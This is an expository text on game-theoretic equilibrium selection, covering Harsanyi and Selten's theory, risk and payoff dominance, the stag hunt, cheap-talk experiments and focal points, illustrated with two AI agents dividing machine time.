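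Tests with gambles could reveal the shape of A's utility function. An agent with a utility of x²/100 would prefer a coin toss between all 100 hours and none to 50 hours for certain, while one with a utility of x would be indifferent. No test of A's choices could determine the unit of its utility, so developers who want their agents to use the equal-gains or utilitarian rule would have to agree on one.

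## Harsanyi and Selten's theory of one solution for every game

The bargaining rules discussed so far take a set of utilities and a fallback and return one agreement. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that works on the strategies themselves and picks one equilibrium in every finite game, negotiation or not. They published it in 1988 as *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. In his foreword, Robert Aumann compared the theory to the first heavier-than-air flying machine, because its main lesson was that such a theory was possible. Two AI agents that used it would not have to guess which equilibrium the other had in mind, as long as their models of the game led it to the same answer.

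### Three postulates

According to van Damme, the theory rests on three postulates. It must recommend exactly one combination of strategies. The recommendation must be self-enforcing, so it has to be a Nash equilibrium. The theory must also apply to every game, whatever its context.

Harsanyi and Selten call the last postulate the assumption of endogenous expectations. Players' expectations of each other must follow only from the mathematical structure of the game, meaning its players, moves, information and payoffs. Suppose agents A and B have split the hours on other machines 70/30 for a year and now meet to divide 100 hours on a new one. If this precedent doesn't change either agent's payoffs or options, the theory selects the same division as it would without it.

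Mitzkewitz (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*, explains the theory's aim by imagining an outside expert whom the players ask for advice, perhaps separately. The expert has to recommend strategies that belong to the same equilibrium, and so needs a rule for choosing one. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, trace such stories back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They add that the advice might well depend on real-life features that models usually leave out, a dependence that the principle of endogenous expectations forbids. The story also assumes that both players describe the same game to the expert.

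### Changes that must not matter

Two models of a game that differ only in their names must have the same solution once the names are translated. For example, A's developer may list A as player 1 while B's developer lists B as player 1, and one may write "60/40" where the other writes "option 7". So if swapping the two players leaves a game unchanged, the solution must treat them alike.

A model can hide such a symmetry. A payoff table has no order of moves, but a game tree shows moves one at a time, so it has to put one player first. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* points out that this can destroy the symmetry, and suggests that people may play different equilibria depending on who moves first. If neither player sees the other's move, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives the same answer whichever player the tree puts first, because the form in which they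 analyse games does not record an order that nobody observes.

As in Nash's theory, changing the zero or the unit of a player's payoffs must not change the solution. When A could get 36 hours elsewhere, it was willing to name a 60/40 division only if it was at least 60 per cent sure that B would name it too, because 36/60 is 0.6. In minutes, the ratio is 2,160/3,600, which is also 0.6.

Suppose a third agent, C, will schedule its own jobs around whatever A and B agree, and nothing C does affects the choice facing them. A and B then form what Harsanyi and Selten call a cell. The theory must solve the cell as a game of its own, then solve C's problem taking the cell's solution as given. A and B still form a cell if C affects their payoffs, provided that C only shifts or rescales them, for example by doubling the value of every hour to A.

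**Later stages.** Suppose the agents meet again on Tuesday if Monday's talks fail. The theory solves Tuesday's meeting as if it were a whole game, then replaces it with the payoffs of its solution. If that solution gives each agent 45 hours, Monday's game has a fallback of 45 hours each. What happens on Monday can affect how the agents play on Tuesday only if it changes the game they face.

### The standard form

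Harsanyi and Selten analyse games in the standard form, which is intermediate between the game tree and the payoff table. It splits each player into decision-makers, one for each situation in which the player may have to choose, all of whom receive that player's payoff.

Suppose only two divisions are possible, 75/25 and 25/75. A first decides whether to leave and take 50 hours on a second machine, in which case B gets nothing. If A stays, both agents name a division at the same time, and they get nothing if they name different ones. In a table, A chooses once among three complete plans: leave, stay and name 75/25, or stay and name 25/75. The standard form splits A into two decision-makers, one who chooses whether to leave and another who names a division.

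Harsanyi and Selten wanted every decision to make sense if play reached it, even by mistake. Splitting each player into a separate decision-maker for each decision achieves this, because a mistake in one decision then implies nothing about the next. They also wanted all of A's decision-makers to have the same expectations about B, so the standard form records which decision-makers belong to the same player.

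In this example, the theory solves the naming stage first. Both agents are in the same position at that stage, so the solution is the only equilibrium that treats them alike, in which each names its own favourite division three times in four. Each then expects 18.75 hours, so A leaves with its 50 hours and B gets nothing.

### From small errors to one equilibrium

Before solving a game, the theory alters it by assuming that each decision-maker picks each available option by mistake with some small probability ε, the same for all options. It then solves the altered game for smaller and smaller values of ε and takes the limit. The mistakes ensure that play sometimes reaches every decision, so no equilibrium can rely on a threat that would be foolish to carry out.

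The theory next splits the game into cells and solves each one. Within a cell, it removes inferior strategies. A strategy is inferior if another is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others as well. If several of a player's strategies have identical consequences, the theory merges them into a lottery that gives each the same chance. If these removals create new cells, it splits the game again.

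The theory then takes one candidate equilibrium from each of the smallest sets of strategies that are closed under best replies. A set is closed in this way if it contains every strategy that is a best reply when a player expects the others to choose from the set. An equilibrium in which each player has only one best reply forms such a set by itself. If A and B have to name the same division of the 100 hours, every division that gives both of them something is a candidate, but the equilibria in which they choose at random are not.

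Finally, the theory compares the candidate equilibria, first by payoff dominance, which rejects a candidate if another gives every player more. If payoff dominance does not decide between two candidates, the theory uses risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for players unsure which of the two the others will play.

Risk dominance can form a cycle. In *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories*, Van Damme (1990) constructed a game with equilibria P, Q and R, in which P risk-dominates Q, Q risk-dominates R and R risk-dominates P. Harsanyi and Selten break such a cycle by having the players start from equal probabilities for all three equilibria. Using only risk dominance, their theory then selects Q. A variant by Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen, which takes account of how strongly each equilibrium resists the others, selects P. Repeatedly deleting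 dominated strategies leaves only R.

### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten use the tracing procedure to get from a player's first guess about the others to an equilibrium. It starts from a prior, p, which gives a probability for each strategy of each player. For a number t between 0 and 1, player i's payoff when the players plan to play s is

u_i^t(s) = t × u_i(s) + (1 − t) × u_i(s_i, p)

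Here u_i(s) is the payoff if the others do what they now plan, and u_i(s_i, p) is the payoff if they behave as the prior predicts. At t = 0 each player chooses the best reply to the prior. At t = 1 the prior has no weight and the players are in the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium as t rises and selects the one it reaches at t = 1.

The comparison of 60/40 with 50/50 when A could get 36 hours elsewhere shows how this works. B would name 60/40 only if it thought A at least 5/9 likely to name it. A treats every probability that B might hold as equally plausible, so A's prior gives B a 4/9 chance of naming 60/40. B initially plans to name 60/40, so A's payoff from naming it is

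60 × [t + (1 − t) × 4/9]

At t = 0 this is 26.7 hours, less than the 36 A can get by leaving, so A plans to leave. The payoff reaches 36 at t = 0.28, and from then on A plans to name 60/40. B never changes its plan, and the procedure ends at 60/40.

In some games the path splits, so this linear version gives no single answer. Harsanyi and Selten therefore designed a logarithmic version, which adds a penalty that grows as a player's probability of using any strategy approaches zero. Van Damme reports that in 1991 Schanuel and colleagues found gaps in the original argument for this version, repaired it, and proved that the procedure works.

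### Listing a strategy twice

In the same survey, van Damme shows that the solution can depend on how often a model lists a strategy. In his example, player 1 can stop the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Otherwise, both choose left or right at the same time. Player 1 gets 1 if they match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Player 1 always stops, because continuing never gives more than 1. This leaves open what player 2 plans to do if player 1 continues by mistake.

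Suppose the modeller writes the game as a table and sets ε at 1 per cent:

| Strategies listed for player 1 | Player 1 goes left by mistake | Player 1 goes right by mistake | Solution for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, left, right | 1% | 1% | Left or right, half the time each |
| Stop, left, left again, right | 2% | 1% | Right |
| Stop, left, right, right again | 1% | 2% | Left |

The duplicate adds nothing to what player 1 can do. The theory merges duplicates only after adding the errors, so the merged strategy keeps the errors of both copies. As ε shrinks, the 2-to-1 ratio between the errors stays the same, and so does player 2's choice.

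Merging duplicates before adding the errors would fix this example, but a modeller can also list a lottery over existing strategies as a separate strategy. If player 1's list includes "toss a coin, then stop on heads and go left on tails", choosing this strategy by mistake leads to left half the time. Player 1 then goes left with probability 1.5 per cent and right with probability 1 per cent, so player 2 chooses right.

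Player 1 stops in every version of this game, so the duplicates change only what would happen after an error. In other games, duplicates can also change what a player receives. Suppose player 2 must choose before learning whether player 1 stopped, and player 1 receives 3 for stopping if player 2 chose left and 2 if player 2 chose right. Player 1 still always stops, but listing left twice lowers player 1's average payoff from 2.5 to 2, because player 2 then always chooses right.

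Brandl and Brandt (2024) state a requirement that rules this out. They call two of a player's actions clones if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. Deleting a clone must not change the other players' strategies or the probabilities of that player's remaining actions.

### An option that neither agent would choose

One strategy dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In his 1990 paper, van Damme showed that Harsanyi and Selten's theory can select an equilibrium that disappears when players repeatedly delete dominated strategies. The following small game has this property. A and B each choose X, Y or Z, and the table shows the hours that an agent gets from its own choice:

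| Own choice | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 1 |

X always gives nothing, so neither agent would choose it on purpose. Once X is deleted, Z dominates Y, so both agents choose Z for one hour each.

The theory adds the errors before it deletes any options. If B means to choose Y and ε is 1 per cent, A expects 10 hours from Y and 9.91 from Z, because Y does better than Z if B chooses X by mistake. Both agents choosing Y is therefore an equilibrium of the altered game. The theory selects this equilibrium because it gives each agent about 10 hours, compared with about one if both choose Z.

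If the modeller had not listed X, Z would have been better than Y even with errors, and the theory would have selected Z. If only A's model lists X, A chooses Y and B chooses Z, which gives A nothing and B 10 hours.

It isn't obvious that the theory goes wrong here, since 10 hours each is the better result. The case for repeated deletion is also disputed because, as Hillas and Kohlberg note, deleting dominated strategies in a different order can change what is left. But Z is strictly better than X whatever the other agent does, so the theory also violates a milder requirement. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) requires only that deleting a strategy like X should leave a game's solutions unchanged.

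In both examples the errors decide the outcome because a player would otherwise be exactly indifferent. Once player 1 has stopped, player 2 gets the same payoff whatever it planned, and Y and Z do equally well against Y. When A and B only have to name the same division of the machine time, 50/50 has the largest product of gains by a clear margin, so sufficiently small errors cannot change the selection. Indifference is common, however, in games where one player's move can make the other's irrelevant, as A's departure does.

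### Solutions that jump

A small change to a number in the model can also change the solution greatly. Harsanyi and Selten applied their theory to a negotiation in which only one side may have an alternative, and only that side knows whether it does. In terms of machine time, A has no alternative, and B has one worth α hours with probability one half. According to van Damme, A asks for 50 hours when α is zero and for fewer as α rises. While α is below about 81, B agrees whether or not it has the alternative. Above that point, a B that has the alternative names a division that gives A nothing, so the talks fail and, at α = 82, the agents lose 18 hours they could have shared.

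Some of the jumps have no obvious meaning. Güth and Selten studied the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery, and admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for the jumps in its price. Van Damme and Güth traced a jump in a model of job applicants to the theory's own procedure. When few applicants are unproductive, there is only one candidate equilibrium, in which productive and unproductive applicants behave alike. Once the share of unproductive applicants passes a threshold, an equilibrium in which the two groups behave differently also becomes a candidate, and the theory selects it by risk dominance.

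Two agents with slightly different estimates can therefore select different divisions. Suppose the only divisions on offer are 60/40 and 50/50, and disagreement leaves A with a fallback of d hours and B with none. Risk dominance selects the division with the larger product of gains, so it selects 60/40 when 40(60 − d) exceeds 50(50 − d), that is, when d is above 10. If A estimates its fallback at 11 hours and B estimates A's fallback at 9, A names 60/40, B names 50/50, and they reach no agreement. Nash's formula would also switch at d = 10 here, because there are only two divisions to choose from.

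### Kohlberg and Mertens give up uniqueness

In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens instead required the solution to stay the same when a modeller adds or deletes a strategy that is equivalent to another strategy or to a lottery over others. They also required that every game have a solution, that rational players avoid dominated strategies, and that the solution fit with reasoning backwards from the end of the game.

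No single combination of strategies can satisfy these requirements in every game. In van Damme's stopping example, suppose the modeller adds a lottery that stops with probability λ, where λ is below one half, and otherwise goes left. The new table also describes a game in which player 1 first decides whether to stop and then chooses between left, right and the lottery. Reasoning backwards in that game gives player 2 a single plan, going left with probability (1 − 2λ)/(2 − λ). This is one third if λ is 0.2 and one quarter if λ is 2/7. Since the lottery was redundant, the solution of the original game should arguably include each of these plans. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore defined a solution as a set of equilibria.

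Selecting a set rather than a single equilibrium makes little difference in this example, because player 1 stops in every equilibrium in the set. The two approaches differ more when A can either leave for 50 hours or stay and name 75/25 or 25/75. Staying to name 25/75 gives A at most 25 hours, so leaving is always better. If A stays, B can therefore infer that A will name 75/25, and B's best reply is to name it too. A therefore stays and gets 75 hours, whereas under Harsanyi and Selten's theory A leaves with 50.

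If B had the 50-hour alternative instead, the same argument would lead to 25/75. Kohlberg and Mertens must therefore accept both divisions as solutions of the naming stage and let what came before it determine which one applies. The requirement of endogenous expectations rules this out, because the naming stage is the same game in both cases. Van Damme considers both views coherent and leaves the choice to the reader.

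Without an earlier stage of this kind, the set-based approach does not help A and B to choose. Every division of the hours that gives both agents something is an equilibrium in which each agent has only one best reply, and van Damme notes that such equilibria pass every test of self-enforcement that theorists had proposed.

### Why consistency leaves every equilibrium standing

Norde, Potters, Reijnierse and Vermeulen published a theorem in 1996 showing that this conflict extends beyond duplicated strategies. The theorem concerns a requirement called consistency. Suppose a theory solves a game for A, B and an administrator, and the administrator is then committed to its part of the solution. Consistency requires the parts recommended to A and B to also be a solution of the game that remains between them.

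The theorem adds two weak requirements. Every game must have at least one solution, and a player alone in a game must maximise its payoff. Van Damme reports that the only solution concept that meets all three requirements is Nash equilibrium, with every equilibrium included.

Consistency and the one-player requirement together imply that every solution is a Nash equilibrium, because each player must be choosing a best reply once all the others are committed. The proof then uses the fact that any equilibrium of any game is part of the only equilibrium of some larger game. Suppose A and B divide the hours 60/40 in the only equilibrium of one larger negotiation, and 50/50 in the only equilibrium of another. Each larger negotiation must have a solution, so its only equilibrium is that solution. Once the extra players are committed to their parts, A and B face their original game in both cases,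 so consistency makes both 60/40 and 50/50 solutions of that game. The same argument works for every other equilibrium, so a consistent theory cannot exclude any of them.

*An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1997) proves a similar result for abstract economies, in which one party's options can depend on what the others choose.

Crescenzi finds the same problem without adding or removing players. Suppose A can name only 60/40, while B can name 60/40 or 50/50. B does best to name 60/40, so that must be the solution. The same is true if B can name only 60/40 and A has both options. Under his merging axiom, a combination that solves both games must also solve the game that combines their options, in which both agents can name either division. The same reasoning makes 50/50 a solution too, so a theory that selects only one of the two violates the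 axiom.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory avoids the theorem because it fixes one group's solution and then solves for the other players only when that group is a cell, meaning that its members face the same strategic problem whatever the outsiders do. In the larger games that the proof uses, the extra players and the original ones affect each other, so neither group is a cell. Harsanyi and Selten could defend this restriction by saying that the administrator's decision was never fixed for A and B, since it depended on what the administrator expected them to do. A critic can answer that if A and B are certain of the decision, their choices and payoffs are the same as if it were fixed.

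Two developers may draw the boundary of the model differently, with one including the administrator as a third player and the other treating the administrator's expected decision as one of the rules. Even if both predict the decision correctly, the theory can give them different divisions.

### Two agents that run the theory on different models

If A and B both use Harsanyi and Selten's theory, they will select the same agreement when their models differ only in the names of players and options, the units of payoff, the order of moves that nobody observes, or the presence of an agent such as C that cannot influence them. They might select different agreements if their models list different strategies, even when the extra strategies look harmless. For example, one developer's software might list "50 hours" and "two days and two hours" as separate claims. This would not matter in a plain division,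 but it could matter wherever a player's choice depends on which mistakes are more likely.

The agents can also disagree because one model has more stages than the other. In the example with 75/25, 25/75 and A's 50-hour alternative, suppose A's developer writes the game as a table in which A chooses once among leaving, naming 75/25 and naming 25/75. Naming 25/75 can never give A more than 25 hours, so the theory removes it. The two remaining candidates are that A leaves while B plans to name 25/75, and that both agents name 75/25. Both agents get more from 75/25, so the theory selects it.

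B's developer models the same situation as two stages, with A first deciding whether to stay. In that model, the theory's solution is for A to leave, and if A stays anyway, B names 25/75 three times in four. When the agents meet, A stays and names 75/25, and B agrees only one time in four. A gets 18.75 hours on average instead of the 50 it would have had by leaving, and B gets 6.25. If the agents swap models, A leaves with 50 hours and B gets nothing, although B was ready to name 75/25 and take 25 hours. Both models have the same payoffs, and both agents have applied the theory correctly.

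## The stag hunt: payoff dominance against best-reply invariance

Harsanyi and Selten's theory can also select different equilibria in two models that have the same strategies and, for any given belief, the same best choices. The standard example is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's description of hunters who can either catch a stag together or hunt hares alone.

For agents A and B, the stag is an ambitious joint deal and the hare is a safe separate contract. Suppose each agent must commit, without seeing the other's choice, either to a joint run on the machine or to a contract of its own. The joint run works only if both join. Separate contracts compete for the same slots, so a contract pays more if the other agent does not have one. These are the payoffs, with A's first and each point worth ten hours:

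| | B joins | B takes a contract |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A takes a contract | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both join, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both take contracts. The joint run payoff-dominates the contracts because it gives each agent 4 instead of 2, but it is riskier. If A thinks B will join with probability p, A expects 4p from joining and 3p + 2(1 − p) from a contract, so A should join only if p is at least 2/3.

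### Why safety wins on risk

Harsanyi and Selten measure how safe an equilibrium is by how much each player would lose if they alone abandoned it. An agent that leaves the joint run for a contract gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. An agent that gives up its contract while the other keeps one gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The product of the two agents' losses is 1 for the joint run and 4 for the contracts. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other, so the contracts are selected. When the agents have to name the same division, comparing these products amounts to comparing Nash products.

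Van Damme explains that four axioms lead to this rule in games with two players, two strategies each and two equilibria of this kind. First, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither dominates. Second, neither dominates if the game looks the same from both sides but the players prefer different equilibria. Third, best-reply invariance requires the same dominance relation in any two games where each player's best strategies are the same for every belief about the other player. Fourth, if an equilibrium is not dominated, and one player's payoff from it rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it must dominate.

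Suppose A and B can name only 60/40 or 40/60, and get nothing if they name different divisions. A should name 60/40 if it thinks B is at least 40 per cent likely to do so, and B should name it if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to. These thresholds add up to 100 per cent. The game is symmetric and the agents prefer different divisions, so neither division dominates. By best-reply invariance, neither equilibrium dominates in any other game with these thresholds. Changing the two shares gives every other pair of thresholds that adds up to 100 per cent, so the same is true of those games. Raising a player's payoff from an equilibrium lowers that player's threshold for choosing it, so an equilibrium dominates when its thresholds add up to less than 100 per cent. In the stag hunt, each agent's threshold for joining is 2/3, and the two add up to 133 per cent, so the contracts dominate.

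### Subtracting 3

Now subtract 3 points from each agent's payoff whenever the other agent joins:

| | B joins | B takes a contract |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A takes a contract | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only B's choice determines whether A loses the 3 points. In both tables, A's expected gain from joining instead of taking a contract is 3p − 2, so A's best choice under any given belief is the same as before. But the contracts now give both agents more than the joint run does.

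Payoff dominance selects the joint run in the original game and the contracts in the reduced one, but best-reply invariance requires the same selection in both games, so no rule can satisfy both principles. Risk dominance selects the same equilibrium in both games, because the subtraction leaves the losses from abandoning each equilibrium at 1 and 2. Harsanyi and Selten use best-reply invariance to justify risk dominance, but their theory gives priority to payoff dominance, so its overall solution is not invariant.

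Theorists call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ between them only by terms that depend on the other players' actions. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that such games always have the same Nash equilibria. The case for treating them alike is that a player acting alone cannot change the terms added to their own payoff. The objection is that the two players can change these terms by acting together, since both get the extra 3 points if both join.

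*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) points out that best-reply invariance also rules out wealth effects, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs must not change that player's behaviour. If the payoffs are sums of money, a person who takes more risks when richer violates this requirement.

### Two developers who simplify differently

Suppose A's developer uses the original payoffs, while B's developer uses the reduced table, which removes everything that B's own choice cannot affect. This simplification doesn't change B's best reply to a fixed prediction of what A will do, but it does change which equilibrium Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects. Both agents use that theory, so A joins and B takes a contract. In the original payoffs, A gets 0 and B gets 3. Each would have got 4 if both had used the original table, and 2 if both had used the reduced one.

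If A knows that B's developer may have simplified the payoffs, A should join only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B is using the original payoff table. If both agents instead rely on risk dominance, they take contracts whichever table each uses, but each gets 2 points less than it would from the joint run.

### The case for collective rationality

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they assumed that rational players could rely on each other's collective rationality. In the stag hunt, each player would join if it could trust the other to join, and both would like to have that trust. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a related argument that draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know that if they could talk, they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, so they can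 reach the same conclusion without talking.

Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of deriving it from individual choices. They ask whether a person would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium is for both to accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept too. They think many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

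Applying payoff dominance to part of a group can also leave the whole group worse off. In an example from van Damme, restated here, an administrator can close the machine, which gives A, B and the administrator 1 point each, or leave it open. If it stays open, A and B each choose plan X or plan Y. If both choose X, all three get 2. If both choose Y, A and B get 3 each and the administrator gets nothing. If they choose different plans, nobody gets anything. Once the machine is open, payoff dominance between A and B selects plan Y. The administrator expects this and closes the machine, so everyone gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get under plan X.

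### Aumann's argument about talk

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talking beforehand cannot create trust in such a game. If A plans to join, it gets 4 if B joins and 0 otherwise. If A plans to take a contract, it gets 3 if B joins and 2 otherwise. Either way, A wants B to join, so it will say "I will join" whatever it plans to do. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the message.

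The argument applies only to the original payoffs. In the reduced game, an agent planning to take a contract gets 2 if the other does the same and nothing if the other joins, so it has no reason to pretend that it will join. The two games have the same best replies, but agents have different incentives to tell the truth in them. Best-reply invariance is therefore harder to defend when agents can exchange messages first.

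Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book. They accepted that free communication might not lead players to the better equilibrium. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must build it into the theory from the start.

Joseph Farrell replied that he found Aumann's argument compelling if a player chooses a move before sending the message, but thought the matter unclear if the player sends the message first. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of the argument but still suspected that talk would help. A player who expects the other to believe "I will join" does best to join, so the message can be honest if the players expect it to be.

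Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these views with 252 people in Barcelona, who played three stag hunts for money. In one of them, the payoffs in pesetas were 50 plus ten times those in the machine example. Without messages, both players chose the ambitious option in 21 per cent of pairings. When one player first marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a form and then chose, the figure was 84 per cent.

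He tested Farrell's point with a riskier game, in which a player should choose the ambitious option only if at least 6/7 sure of the other:

| Order of decisions | Both chose the ambitious option |
|---|---|
| No messages | 13% |
| Message, then choice | 88% |
| Choice, then message | 38% |

The 38 per cent is an average over six groups that behaved very differently. In two groups nearly everyone chose the ambitious option, and two others quickly settled on the safe one. The difference between these results and those without messages was not statistically significant under the most cautious test.

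Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept the promise only about a tenth of the time. A general reluctance to break a written promise therefore cannot explain the high figures in the stag hunts.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found stronger support for Aumann. In their experiments at the University of Manchester, both players announced a choice by computer at the same time and then chose. Choosing the ambitious option paid 1,000 points if both players did so and nothing otherwise:

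| Safe payoff if the other is safe / ambitious | What a safe player wants the other to choose | Both announced ambitious | Both then chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 800 | No preference | 148 times | 93% |
| 700 / 900 | Ambitious | 130 times | 25% |
| 900 / 700 | Safe | 25 times | 72% |

Aumann's argument applies only to the 700/900 game, where most agreements failed. The games also differ slightly in risk, because a player should choose the ambitious option only if at least 80, 87.5 and 75 per cent sure, respectively, that the other will choose it too. Risk alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the 800/800 and 700/900 games, because without announcements, behaviour in them did not differ significantly.

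Players could trust each other's announcements more in the 900/700 game, but this did not lead them to the better equilibrium. Only about half of the announcements were for the ambitious option, and most players settled on the safe one, which paid nearly as much.

Charness repeated the 700/900 game in Barcelona with a written message from only one player, and both players chose the ambitious option 84 per cent of the time. The results may differ because one-way messages are easier to interpret or because the two groups of subjects had different expectations, but he does not claim to know the reason.

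### Harsanyi's 1995 theory

Aumann's argument eventually persuaded Harsanyi. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he dropped payoff dominance and used only risk dominance. He also replaced pairwise comparisons of equilibria, which can form a cycle, with a single comparison of all the equilibria to find the least risky. In the stag hunt, the new theory selects the contracts under either set of payoffs.

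Van Damme and Hans Carlsson gave another reason for choosing the safer equilibrium, based on small errors in each player's estimate of the payoffs. In van Damme's illustration, applied to the machine, two contracts yield x points each, a lone contract yields x + 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. In the original game, x is 2. Each agent sees x with a slight error and knows that the other does too.

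An agent that sees x above 3 by more than the possible error takes a contract whatever the other does, since a contract pays more than 4 even if the other joins. An agent that sees x at about 3 thinks the other is at least as likely as not to take a contract. It expects at most 2 from joining and at least about 3 from a contract, so it takes a contract too. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower values. An agent that sees x clearly below 0 always joins, and similar reasoning extends this to higher values. The two lines of reasoning meet at 1.5, where an agent that thinks the other equally likely to join or not is indifferent.

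Both agents therefore take contracts when x is 2, although they know the joint run would be better for them both. This gives separately built agents with imperfect estimates a reason to expect the safer outcome, provided they know how the errors arise and can follow many steps of reasoning.

With more than two players, risk dominance no longer gives a single answer. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four language models play a stag hunt in which each gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Three methods described by van Damme and Carlsson all reduce to the same rule for two players but disagree here:

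- Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, each player initially expects each of the others to hunt the stag with probability 0.7. The chance that all three do so is 0.343, which makes the stag worth 3.43 points on average. This is more than 3, so the definition selects the stag.
- Werner Güth's version compares the products of the players' losses, 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 for the stag and 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 for the hare, and also selects the stag.
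- Reasoning from small errors in the payoffs favours the stag only if the hare pays less than a quarter of the 10 points. It pays 3, so this method selects the hare.

Four developers could all instruct their agents to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium and still get a mixture of stag and hare hunters.

### The same best replies, different play

Best-reply invariance can also be used to predict that people will play two games with the same best replies in the same way. Such games can still differ in the optimisation premium, the amount a player gains by choosing the better option over the worse one. For example, suppose a contract in the machine example always pays 4 and a successful joint run pays 6. An agent should still join only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will join, but the premium doubles at every belief.

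Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, studied games that differ in this way. They found that a larger premium led subjects to choose best replies more often and to respond more strongly to the history of play.

Raising the premium can also change how risky each option looks. In the example, a contract goes from paying 2 or 3 to paying 4 for certain, while the gap between the best and worst results of joining grows from 4 points to 6. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two effects by comparing three stag hunts. Raising the premium while keeping the relative spread of the two options' payoffs constant did not change how often subjects chose each option. Changing the relative spread while keeping the premium constant changed their choices sharply.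 Games with the same premium at every belief have the same best replies, so these subjects did not behave as best-reply invariance predicts.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had subjects play a series of similar stag hunts and found that when a convention emerged, play converged to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. This replicated a result from 2000. Risk dominance is therefore not a reliable guide to what people will do either, especially if they have played similar games before.

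### Stag hunts and payoff changes with language models

Researchers have begun to test language models on such games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) compares a four-player stag hunt with and without a round of messages and finds that messages help the models cooperate. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* lets each model broadcast one non-binding word before it chooses. In that game, hunting hare yields 3 points whatever the others do, so a hare hunter has no reason to mislead them, and the game does not test Aumann's argument.

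*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the machine example's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and a riskier version with 5, 4, 3 and 0. A model should hunt the stag only if it thinks the probability that the other player will do the same is at least 2/3 in the first version and 3/4 in the second. A model that plays the two versions differently may therefore be responding correctly to the greater risk.

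*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests a milder requirement, that the unit of payoff should not matter, by multiplying every payoff by the same constant. All five commercial models tested changed how often they cooperated. Some tended to move in opposite directions, and the effect also depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

These results concern cooperation in general and may not carry over to every stag hunt. But if they do, A and B might choose differently just because one developer states the payoffs in hours and the other in minutes.

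## Labels and focal points in division games

When developers describe a negotiation to an agent, they choose a unit of payoff and also give the options names, an order and sometimes a position on a screen. Harsanyi and Selten's theory deliberately ignores names, which is a disadvantage when the possible agreements favour different sides.

### What a rule without labels can achieve

Suppose again that A and B can divide the 100 hours only 75/25 or 25/75, that each chooses a division without seeing the other's choice, and that they get nothing if their choices differ. In units of 25 hours, the agreements are worth 3 to A and 1 to B, or 1 to A and 3 to B. Swapping the agents and the labels of the two divisions leaves this game unchanged, so a rule that ignores labels must have both agents ask for the larger share with the same probability p.

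An agent that asks for the larger share gets 3 if the other asks for the smaller one, which has probability 1 − p. An agent that asks for the smaller share gets 1 if the other asks for the larger one, which has probability p. In equilibrium the two requests must be equally good:

3(1 − p) = p

So p is 3/4. The agents match only if one asks for more and the other for less, which happens with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8. Each agent's expected share is 3/4 of a unit, or 18.75 hours. Even the worse-off agent gets a full unit in either agreement, so both would gain from any rule that settled on one of the two.

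The same holds for any two shares a > b. Each agent expects ab/(a + b), which is always less than b, and the agents never match more than half the time. Even if the agents need not be in equilibrium, they do little better. If both claim the larger share with probability p, each expects 4p(1 − p) units in the 75/25 game, which peaks at 1 when p is one half.

### Schelling's account

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by looking for a clue that each expects the other to notice. In one of his informal experiments, people had to choose heads or tails and succeeded only if they matched. Of the 42 people, 36 chose heads. The reason a clue stands out does not matter because, in Schelling's words, "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key" (quoted in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*).

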